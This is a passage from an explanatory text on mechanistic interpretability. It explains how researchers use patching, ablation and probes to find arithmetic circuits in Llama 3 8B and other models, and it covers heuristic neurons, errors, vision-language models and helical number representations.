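# Circuit analysis of arithmetic in language models and of errors in vision-language models

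## What a circuit is and how researchers find one

Circuit analysis is a method for finding out how a neural network produces a particular kind of output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Developers write the procedure that trains a language model, but training itself produces the steps the model uses to subtract one number from another, in the form of billions of numerical weights. A circuit is a small subset of the model's components that can reproduce, to a stated degree, the model's behaviour on one task. Circuit analysis looks for that subset and tries to work out what each part computes.

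Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace circuit analysis to a 2020 research programme on image-recognition networks, which other groups later extended to language models. Arithmetic became a common test case because each question has one right answer and researchers can generate thousands of questions. More recently, researchers have turned to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text and often answer a question less accurately from a picture than from the same information in words. In both areas, researchers hope that a circuit will show why a model makes mistakes as well as how it gets answers right.

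### One sum, from tokens to logits

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 – 68 =" as its running example for Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads. Llama 3 8B has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so this prompt has four tokens: "226", "–", "68" and "=". The correct answer, 158, is also one token, so researchers can check whether the model solves the problem by looking at a single prediction after the equals sign.

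Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer never replaces the vector. It adds to it:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each component only adds to it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the components, leaving aside some rescaling between steps. This is why researchers can sensibly ask how much one component contributed.

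Attention heads carry information between positions. The vector at "=" starts out with no information about 226 or 68, so heads have to bring it there. A head compares the vector at "=" with the vectors at the earlier positions, turns the comparison into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the vector at "=". If nearly all the weight is on "68", the head in effect copies information about the second number to the position where the model has to produce the answer.

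The other half of a layer is a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number, called its activation, from the incoming vector and adds its own fixed output vector multiplied by that number.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "=" by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If 158 has a logit of 20 and 148 has a logit of 18, the model gives 158 e² (about 7.4) times the probability of 148.

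A circuit is a graph. Its nodes are components, such as attention heads, whole MLPs or single neurons, and its edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. The size of a model's graph depends heavily on which units are chosen as nodes. GPT-2 small, a much-studied model from 2019, has 32,491 edges even when each MLP counts as one node. A circuit is usually defined as the smallest subset of the model's graph that is sufficient to produce the behavior being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically test only whether the subset is sufficient, and do not claim it is the smallest.

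### Activation patching

Researchers test whether a component matters for a sum by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different sum. Nikankin and colleagues' version takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model receives "226 – 68 =", and the researcher records the probabilities of the possible answers.
2. In the counterfactual run, it receives a prompt of the same form with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =". The researcher stores the activations of all components.
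3. In the patched run, the model receives "226 – 68 =" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the stored one, and everything downstream recomputes from there.

If the component had no part in the sum, patching it leaves the answer the same. If it mattered, the patch lowers the probability of 158 or raises that of 38, the answer to the other sum. Nikankin and colleagues measured the component's effect by averaging these two relative changes. Suppose the patch halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubles that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002. The drop for 158 is 100% of its new probability, and the rise for 38 is 100% of its old probability, so the component's effect is 1. They repeated this for each attention head and MLP at each token position and averaged the effects over prompts.

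The counterfactual prompt determines which components a patching experiment can find. Replacing "226 – 68" with "21 + 17" changes both numbers and the operator, so any component that handles either number or the operator may show an effect. Replacing it with "226 – 70" changes only the second number, so only components sensitive to that number would show an effect. None of these patches will reveal a component that only detects that a number should come next, because it behaves the same way on all these prompts.

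The runs above put counterfactual activations into the clean run, which tests whether a component is necessary. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse procedure, which tests sufficiency by inserting clean activations into the counterfactual run and checking whether the original answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why the results can differ. If an MLP needs both numbers and each comes from its own head, corrupting either head ruins the sum, but restoring only one doesn't help because the other number is still wrong. If two heads supply the same number, corrupting one may do no visible harm, while restoring either one helps.

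Researchers have found this kind of redundancy in real models. Backup heads do little until another head fails, then take over much of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect, making the patched component look far less important than it was.

Reusing these measurements also assumes that a head's measured effect on the answer stays the same when an earlier component changes. Patching one component at a time cannot in general show whether this is true. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested it directly on a known pair of heads in GPT-2 small, from the circuit that picks which of two names completes a sentence. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. This supports the assumption for that pair,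 but they call the result exploratory, and it is only weak evidence about arithmetic.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes impractical when the components are single neurons at single positions. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. A gradient here is a slope: it gives the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer would change if one activation changed slightly. The preference is usually a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of the counterfactual one. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, a study of VLMs, score each component by

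score = | (a′ − a) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k |

where a is the component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and each g a gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. They take k = 5. The five gradients come from five runs on blends of the two prompts' input vectors, starting a fifth of the way from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one and ending at the clean one. For a component with a vector output, one multiplies entry by entry and adds up the products.

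Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) added the averaging, called "integrated gradients", in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* to fix a problem. On the clean prompt, the preference for the right answer may have levelled off, so that a small change to a neuron has no effect even though a large one would. If a neuron has activation 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual, and the five gradients are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, then using only the last gradient, taken at the clean prompt, would give the neuron a score of zero. The average gradient is 0.44, so the score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.44 = 0.66.

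Attribution patching only estimates a patch's effect, because multiplying a slope by a distance is exact only if the response is linear, and a transformer's response generally isn't. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) expresses the true effect as slope × change, plus half the curvature × change², plus smaller terms. The single-gradient version keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang found that most of the resulting error comes from how later layers respond to the change, and very little from the curvature of the patched neuron itself. Averaging over blends reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because a blend changes the whole input at once, while a real patch changes one component and leaves the rest of the clean prompt in place.

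This matters more in some studies than in others. With a single gradient, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as they should be. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies mistakes in balancing brackets, returned to real patching after such approximations did not produce circuits that worked well enough in early trials. However, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found attribution methods among the best at locating circuits. The scores seem good enough to produce a shortlist, which then needs to be tested separately. The vertical bars in the formula also discard the sign, so a component that pushes against the right answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

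### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers run that test by removing everything outside the proposed circuit and checking what the model can still do. They remove, or ablate, a component by replacing its output with something uninformative, and there are three common choices of replacement.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It is simple, but later layers may never receive a zero there in normal operation, so the model can break even when the ablated component was unimportant. Hanna and colleagues repeat earlier advice against it for this reason. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many prompts. Averaging over arithmetic prompts removes information about which numbers the prompt contains but keeps whatever all sums have in common. Counterfactual ablation inserts the component's output from one other prompt, exactly as in activation patching. This keeps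 the activations realistic but, like mean ablation, preserves anything the two prompts share. A circuit found with either of the last two methods therefore accounts for what distinguishes one sum from another, and may omit the components that identify the prompt as a sum.

Faithfulness puts a number on what survives:

F = (circuit score − empty score) / (model score − empty score)

The model score comes from the intact model, the circuit score from the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and the empty score from the model with every component ablated. In the arithmetic study the score is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1.00 whenever the right answer comes first. Suppose the circuit alone scores 0.976 and the empty model 0.40. Then

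F = (0.976 − 0.40) / (1.00 − 0.40) = 0.576 / 0.60 = 0.96

Subtracting the empty score avoids crediting the circuit with the 0.40 that the model reaches with everything removed. The two inputs are invented, but 0.96 is the average that Nikankin and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

The figure does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of sums right. On any single prompt, a score of 0.976 means that the circuit ranks another token above the correct one, so its answer would be wrong. The researchers also used only prompts that the full model completes correctly, so their results don't show what the circuit does on prompts the model gets wrong.

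Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for accepting a circuit. The VLM study uses the smallest circuit that scores above 80%, *Failure by Interference* requires 90%, and Bertolazzi and colleagues look for circuits between 99% and 101%. A circuit can score above 100% because ablation may remove components that were working against the right answer.

### Reading a layer without changing it

Researchers also use two tools that need less computation and let them examine activations without changing them. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the vectors at one layer. For Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and token position, each choosing among 1,000 possible answers, and then tested the probes on sums they had not been trained on. The probes could read the answer reliably only at the last position, and only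 from layer 16 onwards.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, as if the computation stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Repeating this at successive layers shows roughly when 158 gets the highest score.

Neither tool shows that the model uses the information a researcher finds with it. A probe might recover from the vector at "=" that 226 is even, but later components might not use that information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the same gap in neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. A probe can also be accurate because it learned the task itself during training. Barez and colleagues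 recommend checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and seeing how much of the accuracy remains.

To show that the model uses the information a probe reads, a researcher has to intervene. They can remove the probe's direction from the vector and see whether the model's answers get worse, or patch in just that direction from another prompt and see whether the answer changes to match. A null result is still hard to interpret, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

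### Models that take images

The VLMs in most of the circuit studies have three parts. An image encoder cuts a picture into small patches and turns them into vectors. An adapter, often a small network, converts these into visual tokens, which are vectors the language model can take as input. A language decoder then processes the visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence and produces the answer as any language model would. The three models in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B) have this structure.

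The design is convenient for circuit analysis because a researcher can give the decoder "56 + 14" as typed text or as a picture of the same characters, and patch the same heads and neurons in both cases. But a typed number occupies a definite position, while its picture may spread over several image patches, so positions in the two inputs do not line up one to one.

The parts also differ in how much training they receive. Developers build most current VLMs by updating the encoder and language model together, according to *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026). Lee and colleagues instead froze both and trained only a 50-million-weight adapter between an existing encoder and GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion weights.

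The logit lens gave clearly misleading results on Lee and colleagues' system. On a photograph of a dog on grass, it read "grass" at the dog's patches through the early layers, and "dog" began to overtake "grass" only in the middle of the network. This suggested that the language model identified the dog gradually. But the logit lens decodes every layer as if it used the last layer's format. Lee and colleagues then used a Jacobian lens, which accounts for how the remaining layers will transform a vector before it reaches the output, and it read "dog" by layer 12 of 78. A linear probe could already distinguish object from background almost perfectly in the adapter's output. So when a study reports that visual information becomes readable "late" in a model, part of the delay may come from the method used to read it.

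### Three claims behind the word "explained"

Papers often say that a circuit explains a behaviour, and the word can stand for claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim about a circuit is that researchers have located its components. Patching and a high faithfulness score support this claim, which can be true even if nobody knows what the components do. Nikankin and colleagues say that earlier work on arithmetic identified a circuit and the flow of information through it but "stopped short" of the mechanism.

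Researchers make a stronger claim when they specify what each component computes. For example, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. Patching alone would not have revealed this, because components with different functions could produce the same loss of accuracy. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation they attribute to a component and to predict which later quantities should change under an intervention and which should not. The MIB benchmark has separate tracks for locating circuits and for finding the variables a model computes with, and different methods lead on each.

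The most demanding claim is that the account predicts behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes prediction on new examples in its definition of a mechanistic explanation. Barez and colleagues propose testing this by showing people the explanation and asking them to predict the model's output on held-out prompts. The score is their accuracy minus that of people who had no explanation. Patching results don't guarantee that an account will predict new cases, because they hold for the kind of prompt the researcher tested. Even someone who could describe every important neuron in the subtraction circuit might be unable to say whether the model will get 731 – 264 right, because that depends on how hundreds of small effects on the logits add up.

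## How Llama 3 8B does sums with many small rules

Researchers knew where the answer to a sum appears in a language model before they knew how the model computes it. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" through four models with 2.8 to 7 billion weights. They patched all the attention heads in a layer as one unit and the layer's MLP as another.

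In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, patching the first layer's MLP had large effects at the positions of the two numbers. At the last position, patching had large effects in the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. These results suggested that attention carries the numbers to the end of the prompt and the late MLPs turn them into an answer. But a large effect at the last position could come either from a block that carries 25 and 7 or from one that produces their sum, 32.

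To tell these apart, Stolfo and colleagues patched between questions with different numbers and the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A block that carries the numbers should still have an effect, while a block that outputs the result should have almost none. In GPT-J, the late MLPs' share of the total effect of all MLPs (added up on a logarithmic scale) fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. The attention blocks showed no such change. The late MLPs' share was also much lower on other tasks, at 8.7% when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact, such as which country has Paris as its capital.

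A training experiment by Stolfo and colleagues gave some further support. Pythia 2.8B, another open model, did badly on questions with three numbers, and its late MLPs had a share of 13.5%. After they trained it on such questions, its accuracy rose to about 40% and the share to 24.7%.

None of this showed what the late MLPs compute. They could contain anything from a procedure like column subtraction to a table of memorised answers.

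### The circuit in Llama 3 8B

Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons to determine whether language models do arithmetic with an algorithm or a memorised table. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, and found broadly similar circuits in all four. They gave the models no worked examples, so that the circuit would not include components that only read the examples. Both numbers in each prompt were between 0 and 300, and division kept only the whole part of the answer (45 ÷ 4 = 11). Each answer had to be a single token, which ruled out negative results. For each operation, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it.

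Keeping only the prompts that a model answers correctly removes little of the data for Llama 3 8B but most of it for the older models. Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions right. Pythia 6.9B gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It gets 75% of divisions right, but this overstates its ability because half of the division prompts have the answer 0.

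In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, with faithfulness of 0.96 to 0.98, while multiplication needs twenty to reach 0.90. Three heads serve all four operations, and each copies information from one position to the equals sign. The head in layer 16 copies information about the first number, the one in layer 2 about the operator, and the one in layer 15 about the second number. When Nikankin and colleagues blocked all earlier attention into the positions these heads read from, the circuit performed as well as before. So the head that reads "68" passes on information about 68 alone, and the circuit doesn't need to combine the two numbers before the equals sign.

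The heads pass on more than the bare token, because the first layer's MLP has already added numerical features to each number's vector. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, another to numbers that end in 8, and another to numbers near 17 or 170.

Linear probes could read the answer from layer 16 onward in this study, but the exact layer depends on the probe and on what counts as reliable. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, repeated much of the analysis on the same model, and their probes first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19. Since the circuit uses almost no attention heads that late, the MLPs in the second half of the network must do most of the computation that produces the answer.

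Those MLPs contain many more neurons than the task requires. For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time, ranked them by effect and kept the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, which gave 3,200 neurons over 16 layers. The circuit still had high faithfulness when they fixed the other neurons in those layers at their average activations. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for an operation are unique to it, so they analysed a separate neuron-level circuit for each of the four operations.

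The number of neurons makes a simple lookup table unlikely. There are 45,451 subtractions with numbers from 0 to 300 and a non-negative answer, so 3,200 neurons are far too few for each subtraction to have its own.

### What single neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues recorded each important neuron's activation at the equals sign for every pair of numbers. They plotted each neuron's results as a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Many grids showed patterns a person could recognise, such as a diagonal band or evenly spaced stripes. The researchers called each pattern a heuristic, meaning a simple rule that narrows down the answer without determining it, and sorted the rules into five types.

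| Type of rule | What the neuron responds to | Example in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Subtraction, layer 24, neuron 12439: result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Subtraction, layer 29, neuron 1647: result divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | Subtraction, layer 16, neuron 360: second number ends in 8 |
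| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Subtraction, layer 30, neuron 8806: raises the logit of 0 |
| Multi-result | The result belongs to a small, unrelated set (division only) | Division, layer 24, neuron 9306: result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The logit lens shows which number tokens a neuron's output vector promotes. The ten numbers that the layer 29 neuron in the table promotes most are all multiples of 8, including 192, 384, 288 and 96. The neuron therefore responds to subtractions whose result is divisible by 8 and raises the logits of numbers divisible by 8. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic.

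One layer 16 neuron responds when the second number ends in 8, but the numbers its output vector promotes most, including 369, 271 and 761, have no visible connection with that rule. This is as expected, because a subtraction whose second number ends in 8 can have any answer. The researchers call this an indirect heuristic and suggest that such neurons supply information for later layers to use.

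### How the researchers matched neurons to rules

Labelling 3,200 grids by hand for each of four operations would be slow and subjective, so Nikankin and colleagues used a program. It tests each neuron against each rule as follows.

1. It takes the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.
2. For a direct heuristic, it multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer for that pair. The product estimates how much the neuron helps the model get that sum right.
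3. It lists all the prompts that satisfy the rule. Call their number k.
4. It lists the k prompts with the highest values for the neuron.
5. It divides the number of prompts that appear in both lists by k. If the result is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

For subtraction, the rule "result between 150 and 180" holds for 4,216 of the 45,451 possible prompts. A neuron gets this label if at least 2,530 of those prompts are also among the 4,216 that activate it most, which is a score of at least 0.6. The rule covers about 9% of all subtractions, so a neuron with random activations would score about 0.09, which makes 0.6 a demanding threshold.

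The threshold of 0.6 is much easier to meet for a broad rule than for a narrow one. The first number is even in about half of all subtractions, so a neuron with random activations would score about 0.5 on "first number is even", and one with a fairly weak preference for even numbers could pass. Nikankin and colleagues had no correctly labelled neurons to calibrate the threshold against, so they chose 0.6 as a compromise between false matches and missed ones, estimating both by hand.

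With this threshold, the program labelled 91% of the important neurons for each operation, or about 2,900 of 3,200. The grids of the remaining neurons showed no clear pattern on inspection.

### Working through 226 – 68

In the sum "226 – 68 =", the first-layer neuron for numbers above 100 responds at "226", and the one for numbers ending in 8 responds at "68". The three shared heads then bring information about the first number, the operator and the second number to the equals sign, where the layer 16 neuron for a second number ending in 8 responds. No one has traced this exact chain from neuron to neuron, but each step is consistent with what the researchers found about the parts.

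In later layers, direct heuristics begin to raise the logits of possible answers. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 responds because 158 lies in its range. The neuron for results divisible by 8 should contribute little, because 158 leaves a remainder of 6.

A rule that favours every number from 150 to 180 can't pick out 158 by itself, but several rules together can. The table shows this with four rules of the types Nikankin and colleagues found. The contribution sizes are made up for illustration.

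| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Tens digit is 5 | Ends in 8 | Even | Total added to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 156 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 178 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 258 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 157 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 148 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules. With one neuron per rule, it leads 156 and 178 by 0.4, which makes it about 1.5 times as probable as either. With five neurons per rule, the lead grows to 2.0, and 158 becomes about 7.4 times as probable. No single neuron has to identify the answer, as long as each wrong answer fails at least one rule.

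In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a rule of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B. Two neurons in layer 18 together signal whether a sum is odd or even. When the researchers set both to zero on questions such as "what month is six months after August?", probability moved from the right month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The model's answer was still roughly right, but less precise.

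The example also shows a gap in the account. To respond when the result lies between 150 and 180, a neuron must already receive something close to the result. It could detect a rough difference through a weighted sum of its inputs that grows with the first number and shrinks with the second. Whether the result ends in 8 depends on the last digits of both numbers and is harder to compute that way. The label describes when the neuron responds, but not how it combines 226 and 68. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) addresses that question by proposing that models store numbers in a periodic form.

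### What happens when the rules are removed

A neuron can match a rule without the model relying on it, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two sets of ablations.

In one test, they removed every neuron with a given label by setting its activation to zero, then tested the model on 100 prompts that satisfy the label's rule and 100 that don't. If the labels are right, removing the neurons for an even first number should reduce accuracy more on prompts like "226 – 68 =" than on prompts like "227 – 68 =". For most rules, accuracy fell further on the prompts that satisfied the rule. Accuracy on those prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

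So the model still solved about two thirds of the sums that a missing rule should have helped with. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons respond to only some of the prompts their label covers, so removing them doesn't affect the rest. The rules also overlap. In the table above, deleting "ends in 8" leaves 158 tied with 150, 152, 154 and 156. If the model also has neurons for results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, they raise the score of only 158 among those five, so it scores highest again.

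The other experiment removed several rules at once. For each prompt, the researchers used the two numbers and the correct answer to work out which rules should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules that did not apply. This happened in all four models, and the effect was stronger in the two Llama models than in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J.

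The comparison with other heuristic neurons makes this good evidence that the labels match what the neurons do. Side effects of zero ablation can't easily explain the difference, because the researchers set activations to zero in both groups. But the result is a little less surprising than it looks, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the neurons, and the score for a direct heuristic already includes how strongly the neuron promotes correct answers. Removing neurons that promote 158 should make 158 less likely. The experiment confirms that these neurons contribute much of the answer, but it doesn't show that they work independently of one another.

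Nikankin and colleagues describe the model's arithmetic mechanism as a "bag of heuristics", an unordered collection of unrelated rules, but Feucht and colleagues found more order in Llama 3.1 8B. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that write to the part of the residual stream carrying the sum. These neurons fall into separate groups. Within a group, the activations repeat at the same interval as the sum increases, and that interval is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Setting all 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When they were kept and the rest of that layer's MLP neurons were removed, accuracy was still 86%.

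Together, these neurons look like a system for determining the sum at several levels of precision, though someone looking at them one by one would probably label them as modulo and pattern rules. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) includes a small qualitative study that also suggests heuristic neurons may be parts of separate circuits for the hundreds, tens and units digits. Both findings are compatible with the ablations, which show that the labelled neurons matter but don't test whether the rules are organised together. The original claim is therefore weakest in calling the rules "unordered".

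### How the rules develop in training

Nikankin and colleagues checked whether a model replaces one method for arithmetic with another during training. They used Pythia 6.9B because its developers published copies of the model saved at regular points during training. They examined a copy every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest with reasonable arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000.

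The researchers took the neurons that carry a given label in the finished model and checked how many already had that label in copies saved earlier in training. The share rose gradually. Each earlier copy also had heuristic neurons that later lost their labels. To measure how much these contributed, the researchers compared the faithfulness of a circuit containing all of a copy's heuristic neurons with that of a circuit containing only the neurons that kept their label to the end. On average, the neurons that kept their label accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution.

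Finally, Nikankin and colleagues repeated the prompt-by-prompt ablation on every copy, with 50 correctly answered prompts per operation. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. If an earlier copy had used a separate algorithm, it should have kept solving some of these sums. They conclude that the model is unlikely to have had such an algorithm at any stage they examined.

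This evidence is convincing for Pythia 6.9B but weaker for Llama 3 8B, because Pythia never becomes good at arithmetic. It gets 43% of all the prompts right at the end of training, and the analysis covers only sums that it could already solve. A model that goes on to solve 95% may develop some organisation that Pythia never does, and the researchers had no intermediate copies of Llama to check.

### Why some sums go wrong

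Llama 3 8B sometimes makes arithmetic errors, as one would expect from a model that uses many approximate rules. Nikankin and colleagues tested two possible reasons for them on 50 prompts that the model answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong.

The prompts that Llama 3 8B answered wrongly matched the rules of more heuristic neurons, on average, than the prompts it answered correctly. This is evidence against one possible explanation of the errors, that too few rules apply to the difficult sums.

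The other possible explanation for the model's wrong answers was that the rules apply but raise the correct answer's logit too little. A neuron might fail to respond to a prompt that its label covers, or its output vector might give the correct answer a low logit. For each prompt, the researchers added up all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the correct answer's logit. The total was slightly higher on average for the prompts the model got right. They concluded that weak promotion of the correct answer is the main reason for the failures.

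This explains little, because the late neurons write the answer and would be expected to give the correct answer less support when the model is wrong. The small size of the difference is surprising. The totals for the two groups of 50 prompts largely overlap, so a prompt's total would not help much in guessing whether the model gets it right.

The total also leaves out the competing answers, and a model's choice depends on differences between logits. Suppose the heuristic neurons add 10.0 to the right answer's logit and 9.0 to the strongest wrong answer's on one prompt, and 9.8 and 10.1 on another. The model gets the second sum wrong, but support for the right answer has fallen by only 0.2, while support for the wrong one has risen by 1.1. Comparing only the support for the right answer would miss most of this change, and wouldn't show whether the model will answer 148 or 168 instead of 158.

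Competition from wrong answers might also explain why the wrongly answered prompts had more matching neurons. Most rules favour many numbers at once, so extra neurons can strengthen neighbouring wrong answers along with the right one. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this, but *Failure by Interference* found something similar when language models close brackets. Most of the components it examined raised the scores of right and wrong tokens together, and errors occurred when unreliable components outweighed reliable ones. In CodeLlama 7B, a single attention head gave the right number of brackets almost every time, while the whole model was right 96% of the time.

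The same study tried to reduce errors on four-token arithmetic problems by ranking attention heads by how often they promote the correct answer, then strengthening the top 30. Pythia 6.9B's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.41% to 34.66%. Llama 3 8B improved by six points on multiplication, by about two on addition and division, and hardly at all on subtraction. The Pythia result is some evidence against the view of Nikankin and colleagues that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture rather than adjustments to a finished model. It doesn't show why the errors occur, because strengthening a reliable head both adds support for the right answer and helps that answer outweigh competing ones.

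Naganna and colleagues provide better evidence that the failures lie in how strongly neurons respond. They looked for calculations that Llama 3 8B gets wrong as bare sums but right when the same numbers appear in a word problem or a line of code. They then copied the activations of a small set of neurons, important in all three formats, from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. So the neurons' output vectors must be able to produce the right answer on those sums when the activations are right. But the copied activations came from runs in which the model had already found the answer, so the experiment doesn't show why the neurons responded differently in the failed runs.

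A model can also have information about the right answer when it gives a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a set of three-digit additions balanced so that half of its answers were wrong. Probes at the equals sign predicted the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy. A probe might do the addition itself, but the digits of both numbers were already readable at layer 5, and probes could recover the answer only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably sharpen partial, noisy information about the result that the model fails to use fully. That fits an account in which the right answer often has considerable support, but slightly less than the wrong answer the model gives.

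### Labels chosen by people, and numbers stored whole

Researchers identified the five types of rule by looking at activation grids and naming the patterns they recognised. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model, and that the unlabelled neurons may follow rules nobody thought to look for. The program also tests only some of the possible intervals, so a neuron that responds when the second number is from 105 to 205 would get the label "100 to 200".

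One neuron can also receive several labels for what looks like a single behaviour. For example, neuron 9208 in layer 31 has the labels "result between 240 and 270", "result between 250 and 300" and "tens digit of the result is 5". The ten numbers its output vector promotes most are 250 to 259, so a person might call it a neuron for results in the 250s. Because these labels overlap, removing all the neurons for "tens digit is 5" also removes part of the rule "between 250 and 300", and the number of neurons that match a prompt depends on how the researchers drew up their list.

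Naganna and colleagues tested how stable the labels are by applying the same program and 0.6 threshold to neurons that matter in bare sums, word problems and code, labelling each neuron separately in each format. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the neurons received exactly the same set of rule families in all three formats. For addition the figure was 53.9%, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. Partial agreement was much more common, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the families a neuron received in two formats, where 1 means identical. The labels capture something real about the neurons, but an individual label is only an approximate description.

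The other main limit is that a similar analysis might lead to different conclusions in models that read numbers digit by digit, according to Nikankin and colleagues. Gemma 2 splits 226 into 2, 2 and 6, and the original LLaMA models also read numbers this way. Llama 3 8B reads a whole number as a single token, so it never receives the separate digits that column subtraction works on. Even in Llama 3 8B, the evidence covers only sums with numbers up to 300 and single-token answers. A longer answer takes several tokens, and the model must get the first one right before it has written the digits that determine whether there is a carry.

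## Numbers stored as a helix and added by rotation

The labels on heuristic neurons don't explain how a model combines two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models store each number as a set of angles and add two numbers by adding their angles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

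### Nine terms for one number

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the vectors that GPT-J holds for the numbers 0 to 360 after its first layer. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into repeating waves and measures the strength of each. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out, so part of the vector repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Another part changes steadily. Along the direction in which the vectors vary most, the numbers 0 to 99 lie almost on a straight line, which breaks off sharply at 100.

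One formula describes both patterns:

vector for a ≈ C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

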